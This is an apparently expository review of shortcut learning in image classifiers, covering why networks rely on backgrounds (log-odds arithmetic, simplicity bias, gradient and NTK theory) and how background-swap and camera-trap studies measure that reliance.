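Suppose a classifier has to tell cows from camels using two cues: whether the animal's shape looks more like a cow's or a camel's, and whether the scene is pasture or sand. Suppose also that the cues are independent given the category, so that the shape cue is right as often on sand as on pasture, both for cows and for camels. Bayes' rule then turns the evidence into a sum:

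log [P(cow | shape, scene) / P(camel | shape, scene)] = log [P(cow) / P(camel)] + log [P(shape | cow) / P(shape | camel)] + log [P(scene | cow) / P(scene | camel)]

The left side is the log-odds of a cow, which is positive when a cow is more likely than a camel and negative when a camel is more likely. The terms on the right represent how common the two animals are, the evidence from the object, and the evidence from the scene. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) calls cues with this kind of independence complementary, and describes earlier work that combined two predictions by adding their log-odds.

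In an invented dataset with equal numbers of cows and camels, the first term is zero. Pasture appears behind 95% of the cows and 5% of the camels, so it adds log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, and sand subtracts the same amount. The shape cue is right 90% of the time, so it adds or subtracts log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. With 1,000 animals of each kind, there are four possible combinations:

| Scene | Shape looks like | Log-odds of a cow | Cows | Camels |
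|---|---|---|---|---|
| pasture | a cow | +5.14 | 855 | 5 |
| pasture | a camel | +0.75 | 95 | 45 |
| sand | a cow | −0.75 | 45 | 95 |
| sand | a camel | −5.14 | 5 | 855 |

The best classifier for these data labels both pasture rows "cow" and both sand rows "camel", so its output depends only on the scene. It is right 95% of the time, compared with 90% for shape alone, but it mislabels all 50 cows on sand, including the 45 that look like cows. No rule based on these two cues is more accurate on this dataset, so these errors don't mean that training failed.

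Shape still affects how confident the classifier is. Training usually minimises the log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the right answer. The lowest possible average loss here is 0.33 with shape alone, 0.20 with the scene alone and 0.12 with both, so training will give weight to both cues. As *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* points out, minimising the average error leads a model to use any informative feature, including shortcuts, which predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere.

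More photographs from the same source would not help, because the figure of 2.94 depends only on proportions and would be the same for a million cows as for a thousand.

If the shape cue were right 99% of the time, it would contribute 4.60, and a cow-shaped animal on sand would have log-odds of 4.60 − 2.94, or about 1.65. The classifier would then answer "cow" with 84% confidence, and it would correctly label about 99% of cows on sand. In this example, shape determines the answer as soon as it is more reliable than the scene. Better object features can therefore prevent mistakes in unusual scenes without any change to the dataset. When a cow is small, blurred or half hidden, however, its shape is weaker evidence, and the scene may again determine the answer.

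Real cues are rarely independent. Tall grass hides a cow's legs, so shape may be less reliable on pasture than on sand. Grass, a fence and the colour green all indicate a pasture, and adding 2.94 for each would count much the same evidence three times. Even without this simplified sum, training will favour using the scene if the scene still helps to predict the label once the model has used what it can get from the object.

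### What the negatives have to show

A scene is evidence for an object to the extent that it is more common in images with the object than in images without it. Torralba and Efros therefore wanted a boat classifier's negative examples to include plenty of water without boats, to push "the lazy classifier" towards using the boat itself.

A hypothetical training set has 1,000 images of boats, all on water, and 5,000 images without boats, of which only 20 show water. P(boat | water) is 1,000 out of 1,020, or 0.98. A classifier that labels every image with water as a boat makes only 20 mistakes in 6,000 images, so training has little left to correct. If the builders add 2,000 images of empty water, P(boat | water) falls to 1,000 out of 3,020, or 0.33, and the same rule makes 2,020 mistakes. The presence of water originally raised the log-odds of a boat by 5.52, but now raises them by only 1.24.

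The classifier now needs a feature that separates water with boats from water without them. That could be the hull, but it could also be a jetty or a harbour wall. If all the empty water is open sea and most of the boats are in harbours, the new negatives replace one scene cue with another. The negatives need to include empty harbours too.

Adding negative images of empty water also can't teach a classifier to recognise a boat out of water. All 1,000 boats in the training set are still on water, so a dry scene still rules out a boat completely. The builders need to add pictures of boats on trailers and in boatyards.

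Torralba and Efros thought the problem was particularly important for classification, which has relatively few negatives. In detection, every window without the object can serve as a negative, so a single photograph of a boat can supply many negatives that show only water. This should weaken the tie between object and scene for detectors, although a window that fits a boat still contains some water.

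Torralba and Efros report a method that Mark Everingham, one of the organisers of PASCAL VOC, suggested for finding useful negatives. The method is to run a few standard algorithms on a very large unlabelled collection, keep the images they accept as showing the object, and remove by hand any that really do. However, the resulting dataset is biased against those algorithms.

In a dataset with many categories, each category's images serve as negatives for the others. Suppose we add 1,000 horses to the cows and camels, 900 of them on pasture. Pasture now appears behind 950 of the 2,000 animals that aren't cows, so its evidence for "cow" against everything else falls from 2.94 to log(0.95/0.475), or 0.69. But its evidence for "cow" against "camel" is still 2.94. Adding horses makes the classifier less likely to label an animal a cow just because it is on pasture, but it may still label a cow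 on sand a camel.

### When the object alone would be enough

People can tell a cow from a camel in almost any clear photograph, so the pixels must contain a shape cue that is nearly always right. A network that had learnt this cue would gain almost nothing from the scene. Large networks can learn very complicated cues, so it is not obvious why they would use the scene at all.

One proposed answer is simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, give the example of telling white swans from bears. Colour is a simple cue that fails only for polar bears, while shape almost never fails but is more complex. They define a cue as simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to get the best accuracy from it.

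In one experiment, researchers stacked a handwritten digit on top of a small photograph. One class combined the digit 0 with a car, and the other combined the digit 1 with a truck. Four kinds of network classified these images with 100% accuracy, but they relied only on the digit. When the researchers shuffled the digits between images, the networks' output scores no longer separated the classes, while shuffling the photographs made no difference. The networks could have learnt to tell the vehicles apart, since one of them got 95.4% right when it was trained on the photographs alone.

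Those networks lost no accuracy by ignoring the photographs, because the digit always indicated the correct label. Shah and colleagues therefore made an artificial dataset in which the simple cue was right only 95% of the time and several complex cues were always right. Networks trained on the complex cues alone reached 100% accuracy on new data. When the simple cue was also present, networks ignored the complex cues and scored about 95%. They still classified 98% to almost 100% of the training examples correctly, so they must have fitted many of the exceptions to the simple cue without learning a rule that worked on new ones.

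Shah and colleagues also proved that, after a few large training steps, a network with one hidden layer relies almost entirely on the simpler of two cues. In the data they considered, both cues always predict the correct label, one is slightly more complex than the other, and the remaining inputs are noise. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that this and similar work used partly artificial datasets because features are easier to define in them.

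Unlike the inputs in these experiments, a photograph of a cow in a field has no separate part that contains only the scene, and nobody has counted the straight pieces needed to recognise a pasture. Shah and colleagues only hypothesise that shortcuts are simple. That is plausible for grass, which has a typical colour and texture, but less so for a kitchen, which a network may have to recognise from its objects.

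### Shortcuts without a simpler cue

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) showed in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that a classifier can rely on the scene even when the object cue is just as simple and more reliable. They studied linear classifiers, which add up weighted inputs, and found two ways this can happen.

The first reason is that the early steps of training give the scene almost as much weight as the object's shape. Suppose cows are labeled +1 and camels −1. The shape cue always matches the label, and the scene cue, which is +1 for pasture and −1 for sand, matches it 95% of the time. If the weights start at zero, all images have the same loss, so the first step changes each weight in proportion to the average product of its cue and the label. That average is 1 for shape and 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 for the scene, so the scene gets 90% as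 much weight as shape.

Further training reduces the classifier's reliance on the scene only slowly, even though shape alone would classify every image correctly. The classifier already gets every image right, so the loss keeps shrinking, and so do the training steps. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the scene's contribution, relative to the object's, falls only in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the training time. Halving this relative contribution requires squaring the training time, for example from a thousand steps to a million.

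In this small example, the classifier still identifies a cow on sand correctly, but with less confidence. It would make mistakes if the scene cue were stronger, or the shape cue weaker, than in training. Nagarajan and colleagues tested the effect in neural networks by copying the typical images in a balanced dataset until they outnumbered the exceptions by ten to one. This changed only the proportions, but the networks became more vulnerable to changes in the added cue.

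The other way depends on how varied the objects are. If a linear classifier can separate the training images, long training brings it towards the smallest weights that give every image a score of at least 1 (the margin) on the correct side. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that fitting more images requires larger weights, perhaps because larger sets contain more rare and difficult examples. Using shape for all 2,000 cows and camels would therefore require larger weights than using the scene for the 1,900 typical images and shape for the 100 exceptions.

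Let r be the size of the shape weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for all the images. With a scene cue of +1 or −1, the weight on the scene, w, satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1

If r is 0.04, w is at least 0.6. Moving an object from its usual scene to the other one then lowers its score by 2w, which is at least 1.2, so a correct answer with a score of 1 becomes wrong. If r is close to 1, w must be close to 0.

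The proofs assume that the object cue is perfect and has the same distribution everywhere, that the scene has only two values in training and is independent of the object given the category, and that the two cues are separate inputs. Photographs don't meet these conditions. The researchers chose easy tasks to show that a classifier can fail even on them, and they expected deep networks on real images to fail in other ways too.

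Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, produced a more severe failure. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs each. One input was a perfect object cue, another was a shortcut that was right 90% of the time, and the rest were noise. The classifier got all the training examples right, but it scored below 40%, worse than guessing, on test examples where the shortcut was right only 10% of the time.

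The classifier had used the shortcut for the typical examples and memorised the exceptions from their noise. Memorising worked because each exception had its own random pattern across hundreds of inputs, but it didn't help with new exceptions, and the classifier got only about 30% of those right. A photograph of a cow on sand also has many accidental details that a network could use to memorise it. If the network does so, its training accuracy won't show that it can't recognise other cows on sand.

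The result depends on Puli and colleagues' choice to make the shortcut input ten times as large as the object cue, so that a small weight on the shortcut had a large effect. They chose this scale to reproduce the finding that networks usually learn shortcuts first. A scene that fills most of an image might have a similar advantage over a small object, but there is no obvious way to tell whether ten is the right factor for a scene such as a pasture.

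### How a shortcut can hold back the object cue

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a network that has to learn a more complex object cue. The label depends on whether two inputs differ, which is the exclusive-or (XOR) rule. Neither input is informative on its own, so the network has to combine them. A third input, the shortcut, matches the label in all but a small share ε of the examples.

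They proved that the shortcut can prevent a two-layer network from learning the rule, even with about as many examples as it would need without the shortcut. As the number of inputs grows, accuracy approaches 100% on the typical examples and 0% on the exceptions. The weight on the shortcut grows exponentially at first. Once the network classifies the typical examples confidently, they barely change its weights any further, and there are too few exceptions to learn the rule from.

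The theorem requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows, so it doesn't cover a dataset in which 5% of cows stand on sand whatever the size of the images. LaBonte and Muthukumar studied a fixed share using simulations and a simplified calculation. In the simulations, a network trained with enough exceptions eventually learned the XOR rule. Some of its neurons came to represent the rule, while others kept the shortcut.

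In the simplified calculation for a single neuron, a neuron that relies only on the shortcut settles at a score of log((1 − ε)/ε), where ε is the fraction of exceptions. This is the shortcut's log-odds, as in the log-odds account, and for 5% exceptions it equals 2.94, as in the pasture example. The object cue then grows at a rate of 2ε(1 − ε) log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 0.28 for 5% exceptions and 0.09 for 1%. The object cue takes roughly three times as long to overtake the shortcut with 1% exceptions as with 5%.

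In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) saw a similar order of learning on coloured handwritten digits. The network learnt the shortcut, colour, early in training, and the digit became dominant only later. Training on smaller batches of images reduced the reliance on colour, while adding random noise to the images increased it. They explain the effect of batch size with a theory that assumes the network already contains separate parts for the shortcut and the object. LaBonte and Muthukumar showed in simulations that such parts can form, but in a much simpler network.

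A different approach uses the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one image changes a network's output for another. In an extremely wide network, the kernel stays almost constant during training, so the errors on the training images can be split into independent patterns that the network corrects at different speeds. With a squared-error loss, the remaining error in a pattern is proportional to exp(−ηkt), where η is the step size, t is the training time and k is the pattern's eigenvalue, so the network learns patterns with large eigenvalues first.

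In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) derived the eigenvalues of the neural tangent kernel (NTK) for a linear network trained on images that fall into groups, such as cows on pasture and cows on sand. If the groups' average images are about equally far from zero, patterns that match the larger groups have larger eigenvalues. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) also uses the NTK to prove that, early in training, a network learns a shortcut faster than the object cue if the shortcut is common and stronger than that cue.

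Lim and colleagues found that larger groups also have more influence after training has finished. If the average images of the groups are at right angles to one another, the weight on a group is

πm / (v + πm²)

where π is the group's share of the images, m is the distance of its average image from zero, and v is the average variance within the groups. Suppose m and v are both 1. Cows on pasture, with 47.5% of the images, get a weight of 0.32, and cows on sand, with 2.5%, get 0.024. If the images within each group were identical, v would be 0 and both weights would be 1. So in this model a network neglects rare groups only because the images within groups vary. But the assumption of right angles means that cows on pasture and cows on sand have nothing in common as images, which is not realistic.

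Training that maximises the smallest margin, which Puli and colleagues blamed for the shortcut, is not its only cause. Lim and colleagues showed that when a strong penalty keeps the scores small, a linear network learns the same decision boundary as one trained with squared error, and that boundary can still depend on the shortcut.

The researchers then tested a standard network, ResNet-18, on two image datasets. One was Waterbirds, in which 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of water and 95% of the landbirds in front of land. The kernel matched the shortcut labels better than the true labels, as the theory predicts. However, the researchers had chosen the shortcut labels based on the network's predictions, so the test used labels that already partly agreed with what the network tended to predict.

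### Where in the network shortcuts form

A network processes an image in a series of layers, and a shortcut could form in any of them. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) tried to find where shortcuts form by training networks on clean and skewed versions of the same dataset. The clean version of Waterbirds had random backgrounds, while the skewed version almost always matched the background to the kind of bird. They tested all the networks on clean images. ResNet-18 had an error rate of 2.1% after clean training and 18.2% after training on the more strongly skewed version.

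They then trained networks in which some layers learnt from clean images and others from skewed ones. When only the last layer learnt from skewed images, almost all of the extra error disappeared, because the last layer can't rely much on the background if the earlier layers don't pass on a strong signal about it. When only the last layer learnt from clean images, about a third of the extra error remained. The earlier layers had lost some information about the birds but kept enough for a last layer trained on clean images to avoid most of the extra mistakes.

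The same broad pattern appeared in four kinds of network and with two other shortcuts, a digit added to the corner of a photograph and a link between gender and hair colour. The earlier layers picked up the shortcut and the last layer or two lost most of the object cue, so no single layer was responsible for the whole effect.

These results seem to conflict with those of Shah and colleagues, whose networks ignored the complex cue altogether. One possible reason is that Tsoy and Konstantinov's main experiments started from networks that had learnt useful object features from ImageNet before they saw a skewed background. Such a network may only need to use those features more. A popular method against shortcuts retrains only the last layer, and LaBonte and Muthukumar note that it depends on the network having learnt the object cue as well as the shortcut.

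## How much of a model's answer comes from the background?

Theory explains why a network might use the scene, but not how much a classifier relies on it in practice. To measure this, researchers cut objects out of photographs and change the background. If a classifier recognises a dog on a lawn but not the same dog on a road, the cause could be the new background or the editing itself. Much of the work in these experiments goes into separating these two effects.

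### ImageNet-9

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, sorted 370 ImageNet categories into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird, insect and fish, and called the result ImageNet-9. They then made seven altered versions of the images:

| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Only-BG-B | black rectangle | original |
| Only-BG-T | rectangle filled with copies of a strip of background | original |
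| No-FG | black silhouette | original |
| Only-FG | original | black |
| Mixed-Same | original | from an image of the same category |
| Mixed-Rand | original | from an image of a random category |
| Mixed-Next | original | from an image of the next category in a fixed list |

A standard algorithm outlined the objects, and the team removed bad cut-outs from the test images by hand. They chose not to use a neural network to fill the holes, because it might have learnt to fill a hole on a flower with an insect.

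Backgrounds alone were informative. Networks trained on the background-only versions got about 40 to 50% right on new images, compared with 11% for guessing. Networks trained on all of ImageNet used this information less and got only 12 to 21% right on the tiled backgrounds.

As in the background-only experiment of 2006, these scores don't show how much a classifier uses the background when the object is there. Comparing the original images with Mixed-Rand doesn't show it either, because pasting leaves rough edges and traces of the old background. Mixed-Same images have the same flaws, so Xiao and colleagues used the gap between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand as their measure. These are the percentages that the network ResNet-50 got right after two kinds of training:

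| Trained on | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 96.2 | 82.3 | 76.3 | 6.0 |
| The nine categories only | 96.3 | 89.9 | 75.6 | 14.3 |

The second network depends more on the background's category than the first, although both lose about 20 points between the original images and the random backgrounds. The first network loses 14 of those points even when the new background comes from the right category, so only the other 6 are due to the background's category, compared with 14 for the second network.

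The gap may understate the effect of the scene, because the nine categories are broad. "Bird" covers 52 ImageNet classes, so a seabird pasted among branches would count as having a matching background.

Across the models tested, the gap was 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points after training on the nine categories. Xiao and colleagues could not explain the difference between the two training sets. Training on finer categories narrowed the gap by only 2.3 points, and training on more images hardly changed it.

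A network trained on ImageNet-9 needed the background to classify an estimated 35% of the test images correctly. This estimate includes every image that the network recognised in its original form but not when the same object was pasted onto a random background. Rough edges around the pasted object and misleading new backgrounds can also cause such failures, so 35% is probably too high.

For 87.5% of the objects, a worst-case search found a background that made the network name the background's category instead of the object's. A typical wrong background is much less misleading, since the same kind of network was still right about three times in four on Mixed-Rand. A few backgrounds caused many of the errors. The most misleading insect background made the network answer "insect" for 52% of the non-insect objects, but most insect backgrounds rarely did so.

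More accurate ImageNet models tended to do better on empty backgrounds, but they also tended to have a smaller gap, meaning that they were less easily misled by the background. These trends are compatible because a model with better object features depends less on the scene when the object is visible. The models tested date from 2020 or earlier, so the figures don't describe current models.

### ImageNet-OOC1k

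In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) test whether a slightly wrong background does less harm than a very wrong one, which comparing matching with random backgrounds can't show. For their dataset, ImageNet-OOC1k, they removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs using inpainting, in which a network fills a hole with plausible surroundings. A person checked every result and repeated the inpainting where necessary. They also collected 12,321 cut-out objects from 918 categories. For the main experiment, they pasted up to four objects from each category onto 260 of the backgrounds and tested 35 models on the resulting 953,862 composite images.

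The first tests separated objects from their backgrounds. When the objects appeared on a black, white or random-noise background, accuracy was 12 to 16 percentage points lower than on the original photographs. On the empty backgrounds, six representative models averaged 13.3% accuracy, compared with 0.1% for guessing among 1,000 categories.

About a quarter of the wrong answers for empty backgrounds still named one of the 25 categories most similar to the missing object, compared with 3% when the researchers shuffled the labels. Some of the other wrong answers named something that was in the picture, such as a seashore.

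To define similarity, Bersch and colleagues used the last layer of a classifier, which has a list of weights for each category. The classifier scores a category by multiplying the image's features by these weights and adding up the results. If u and v are the weights for two categories, their distance is

D = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of weights, so D is 0 when the lists point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. The team put the distances from ten classifiers on a common scale and averaged them.

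For each background, they ranked all the categories by their distance from the object originally in the photograph. If that object was a jacamar, a tropical bird, another bird should rank near and a television far. They therefore measured the distance between the new object and the original one, which stands in for the scene.

Accuracy fell steadily as this distance grew. Between the nearest 25 ranks and the farthest 25, the 35 models lost 9 to 19 points, or 14.5 on average. Part of the loss came from the objects, because some cut-outs are hard to recognise on any background and these weren't spread evenly over the distances. After adjusting for the average difficulty of each cut-out and background, and for position and size, the average loss was 9.9 points.

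The decline is an average over 260 backgrounds. On 76 of them, accuracy tended to rise with distance, and on 25 of those it did so strongly. These exceptions were more often human settings, such as rooms and roads, while the backgrounds with the steepest declines were mostly natural. Bersch and colleagues suggest that a natural scene may create stronger expectations about what belongs in it, whereas a room can plausibly contain many kinds of object. They pasted objects from the same 918 categories onto every background, so the difference can't come from rooms having easier objects. But they did not measure which pairings were plausible, and they present their explanation only as a hypothesis.

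### Is the distance measure circular?

Bersch and colleagues used distances derived from classifiers to predict classifiers' accuracy. Eight of the ten classifiers that supplied the weights were also among the 35 they tested. The decline might therefore reflect how those models organise categories, and might disappear for other models.

The drop remained, averaging 15.4 points for the eight models that had supplied weights and 13.3 points for 21 models from unrelated families. When the team ranked the images using one classifier's weights at a time, seven of the eight models lost about as much under their own rankings (11.4 points on average) as under other models' rankings (11.1).

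The eighth model, ResNet-101, lost 24.3 points under its own distances and 10.9 under the others'. But its distances also produced a large average loss in the other 34 models, 20.5 points, so they were unusual but didn't fit its own mistakes especially well.

The team also calculated new distances from the weights of linear probes, which they trained on the features of three networks that had learnt without labels. The average loss under the combined distances was 12.0 points.

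So the decline appears even when the distances don't come from the tested model's own weights, as long as they come from some classifier. The team also used one of the same three networks to measure how similar the images of two categories looked, without training a probe. Under that measure, accuracy fell and then rose, ending about two points higher than it began. Distances based on the categories' names or their places in WordNet, a dictionary-like database, didn't give a steady decline either.

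The paper's "semantic distance" measures how differently classifiers treat two categories. Classifiers learn their weights from whole photographs, so two kinds of bird may be close partly because both tend to appear among branches. The measure is therefore a sensible way to predict when object and background will favor different answers. It doesn't show how odd the pairing would look to a person, which Bersch and colleagues did not test.

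### Inside the network

A classifier that mislabels a composite image may have failed to detect the object, or it may have detected the object and still given another answer. Bersch and colleagues looked for the second kind of error in a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and repeatedly exchanges information between them. Theirs used 196 patches and an extra summary unit that gives the final answer. They applied the final classifier to each patch separately to see which category it predicted there.

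An error counted as "found-but-lost" if at least 20 patches favoured the right category. This happened in 14% of 75,000 composites, or about a third of the network's errors. In nearly all of these cases, the right category was among the network's top five answers, usually second. In the last step, the patches moved further towards the object while the summary unit moved away from it.

In the found-but-lost cases, an average of 54 patches favoured the right category. A typical object covers only about a tenth of the composite, or roughly 20 patches, so some patches outside the object must also have favoured its category. In images that the network classified correctly and with little conflict, the average was 142.

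Found-but-lost errors explain little of the decline with distance, because they became only slightly more common on distant backgrounds. In most of the additional errors, few patches favoured the object. Found-but-lost errors occurred on 6 to 15% of the images, depending on which of five transformers was used. One of the five had no summary unit and averaged its patches instead, so a summary unit can't be the only cause. A rule that sometimes swapped the first answer for the second raised the original network's accuracy by 5.7 points on the images used to tune the rule, but raised accuracy by only 1 or 2 points on the other four networks.

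Information about the background spreads in a similar way. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, compared what a classifier computes for two versions of an image, one with a cue and one without it. In Waterbirds, for example, the cue is the land or water behind the bird. At each layer, they took the features at the cue's location in the first version and replaced them with those from the second. They then let the network finish and measured how much of the cue's effect had gone:

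W = (z − zₗ) / (z − z₀)

Here z is the score of the predicted category with the cue in the image, z₀ is its score without the cue, and zₗ is its score after the replacement at layer l. Suppose the score for "waterbird" is 8 with water in the image and 3 without it. If an early replacement lowers the score to 4, it removes 80% of the water's effect and W is 0.8, while a late replacement that lowers the score only to 7 gives a W of 0.2.

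In 86 to 93% of cases, W fell and stayed low, typically from about 60% of the way through the network. By then the effect of the water no longer depended on the features at the water's location. In most cases, the differences between the two versions had begun to spread to other locations before W fell.

The phrase "after they are removed" in the paper's subtitle means that Wang and Lu removed the cues from part of the network's later calculations; the cues were still in the image. The classifiers kept using them, so looking only at the object's location in a late layer won't exclude the background. Wang and Lu studied only images in which the cue had affected the score, so their percentages don't show how often backgrounds matter.

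### Adding noise to the object or the background

Researchers can also make part of an image harder to see without pasting anything. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, collected outlines for the objects in about 26,000 ImageNet photographs, which they sorted into ten categories. They added random noise to the pixels of the object or to those of the background, and compared the damage using a score called relative foreground sensitivity:

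RFS = (b − f) / (2 × min(m, 1 − m))

Here b is the accuracy with noise in the background, f is the accuracy with noise in the object, and m is the average of the two. If a model gets 80% right with a noisy background and 60% with a noisy object, m is 0.7. The largest possible difference for that average is 0.6, so RFS is 0.2 / 0.6, or 0.33. Dividing by the largest possible difference allows a fairer comparison between models that cope well with noise and models that don't. A negative score means that noise in the background lowered accuracy more than noise in the object did.

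On average, noise in the object did more harm than noise in the background, but several models were often more sensitive to the background for ships and birds. Maps of the most influential pixels highlighted water and coasts for ships, and twigs and branches for birds.

Training also made a difference. Networks trained to resist adversarial changes (tiny alterations designed to fool a classifier) were more sensitive to the background, relative to the object, than ordinary networks of the same type. This surprised Moayeri and colleagues because earlier work had linked reliance on backgrounds with being easy to fool. All the models were at least 90% accurate on clean images, so large gaps in accuracy don't explain the differences.

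Noise in the background avoids badly cut edges, but the boundary between noisy and clean pixels reveals the object's outline. The noise might also disturb the features of the object, because networks combine information from neighbouring parts of an image. A drop in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the model was using the scene.

### Recognising an object from a blank corner

Model and Shamir's test for bias in seemingly blank areas of images also works with neural networks. Erukude (2024), in *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms*, cut a square 20 pixels wide from the top left corner of every image in six datasets, then trained and tested a network on the squares alone. These are the percentages correct for four of the datasets:

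| Dataset | Whole image | Corner only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| COIL-20 (objects on a turntable) | 100 | 27.8 | 5 |
| Yale Faces | 70 | 17.7 | 6.7 |
| Caltech 20 (mixed web images) | 36.6 | 12.7 | 5 |
| Imagenette (ten ImageNet categories) | 59 | 17 | 10 |

The COIL-20 objects all stand in front of the same plain background, so the corner contains no scene that could identify them. Erukude suggests that small changes in the lighting or the camera's temperature leave traces that people can't easily see. Pictures of the same object would share these traces if they were taken together. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024) describes a similar result from 2008, in which algorithms identified people from a piece of background with no face or hair in it.

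These tests show a bias in how a dataset was made, not a link between objects and scenes. The result for Imagenette is harder to interpret, because the corner of an ordinary photograph often shows sky, grass or wall. Erukude acknowledges that the method can fail to separate such context from traces of the recording process, and that it doesn't work when the object fills the frame.

The backgrounds in ImageNet-9 and ImageNet-OOC1k came from real photographs, and some camera or compression traces may have survived the editing. If those traces differ between categories, they could account for part of the background-only scores, including the 13.3% accuracy on empty backgrounds.

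### Traces of cutting and pasting

An image can still contain information about an object after the object is removed. Xiao and colleagues tested this by training a network only on objects on black backgrounds, so that it could not learn about scenes. It still classified about 23% of the background-only images correctly, twice the rate expected from guessing, probably by using the size of the rectangle where the object had been.

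Cutting an object out of a photograph leaves a hole in its shape, which a model can use to identify the object. *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?* (2026) examines models that identify individual jaguars in photographs. When the researchers filled the jaguar-shaped holes with plausible background, the measured reliance on the background fell for most models, because some of it had come from the silhouette.

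But inpainting can add clues of its own, as Xiao and colleagues feared. *ImageNet-OOC1k* relied on checking the images by eye. Another solution is to repeat the experiment with a different inpainting network. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026), which studied which objects matter most to descriptions of a scene, did this and its main result held.

Pasting an object into a new image can cause problems, such as a visible edge or the wrong size. These could explain a decline with distance only if they got worse with distance. Bersch and colleagues measured 18 properties of their composites, including the object's size, position and outline, and found almost no relationship with distance. In a separate sample of 30,000 composites, the decline was almost the same after they adjusted for differences in brightness and colour across the object's edge. They could not rule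 out problems specific to a pairing of object and scene, such as an object lit from the wrong side for its new scene.

In *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, Li (2026) pasted objects onto different backgrounds, using eight kinds of each from COCO. Li used half of 40 ImageNet classifiers to find the hardest pairing of objects with backgrounds, then tested the other half on that pairing in new photographs. To measure the effect of pasting itself, Li also put each object back onto its own background, and excluded any classifier whose number of correct answers changed by more than 8 out of 800. The 14 that remained got 50.3% right on random pairings and 43.7% on the hardest one. Blurring or trimming the edges of the objects made little difference to this drop.

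Most of the drop came from a few combinations, especially aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea. In the classifiers used to choose the pairing, a building behind an aeroplane lowered accuracy by 51 points compared with plain grey, while clouds lowered it by 4. For dogs, no background changed accuracy by more than about 2 points. The share of a model's answer that comes from the background therefore varies with the object and the scene, even for one set of models. Rarity alone does not explain the drop, since 37% of COCO's aeroplane images also show a building, but only 2% of its truck images show the sea.

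None of the eight backgrounds clearly improved on plain grey for any object, not even sky behind an aeroplane. This raises the possibility that cutting out and resizing the objects caused some of the 12 to 16 point drop in accuracy in ImageNet-OOC1k when objects lost their natural backgrounds. Bersch and colleagues did not check this by pasting objects back onto their own backgrounds. The two results aren't directly comparable, though, because Li scored the classifiers on a choice between eight kinds of object, which leaves less room for a helpful scene to improve accuracy.

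Changing the background also affects object detectors. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) moved single COCO objects onto new natural backgrounds and tested five detectors. The number of missed objects rose by 90 to 227%, while false detections fell. That fall is less informative because the team had chosen backgrounds with no detectable objects. For most kinds of editing they tried, the detectors often failed to propose any box around the object, so lowering the confidence threshold for reporting an object recovered only some of the missed objects.

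Zlotnikov and colleagues scored each pairing of object and scene by NPMI. The detectors did best when the score was near zero, and worse both when the object rarely appeared in such scenes and when it often did. They suggest that an object pasted into a familiar scene may not match the lighting, size or position that the detector has learnt to associate with it there. This pattern differs from the steady decline in ImageNet-OOC1k, but the two studies measured the fit between object and background in different ways.

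Pasting can't be the whole explanation, because a weaker version of the same pattern appears in unedited COCO photographs, which have no pasted edges. Compared with the middle fifth of objects, AP was 23 to 35% lower for the fifth that fitted their scenes least well and 6 to 14% lower for the fifth that fitted best. But objects in unusual places may also be smaller or partly hidden, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the scene either.

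## What happens when objects appear in unusual company or places?

Swapping an image's background leaves traces of editing. Researchers can avoid these by finding unedited photographs in which an object appears somewhere unusual, but the objects in those photographs may be hard to recognize for other reasons too.

### Animals at unfamiliar cameras

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Beery, Van Horn and Perona tested Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service, on photographs of cows. For cows in an Alpine pasture, the top label was "cow", with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, the top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal. For another cow by the sea, the closest label was "mammal".

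A few photographs can illustrate the problem but are not enough to measure it, so the study used images from camera traps. Biologists leave these cameras in the wild, and heat or movement triggers them. No photographer frames the pictures, and each camera's background hardly changes.

The team used 57,868 images from 20 cameras in the American Southwest, with 15 kinds of animal such as coyotes and bobcats. They trained a neural network on images that ten of the cameras took on even days. They then tested it on odd-day images from the same ten cameras and on images from nine others. These are the percentages of animals it got wrong:

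| What the classifier received | Familiar cameras | New cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.1 | 41.0 |
| Only the box around the animal | 8.1 | 19.6 |

Cropping images to the animal halved the error at new cameras, but the classifier still made more than twice as many mistakes there as at familiar cameras. A crop contains little background, so the background can't be the whole explanation. The cameras also differed in lighting and flash, and one of the animals the classifier got wrong was a bobcat in an unfamiliar pose.

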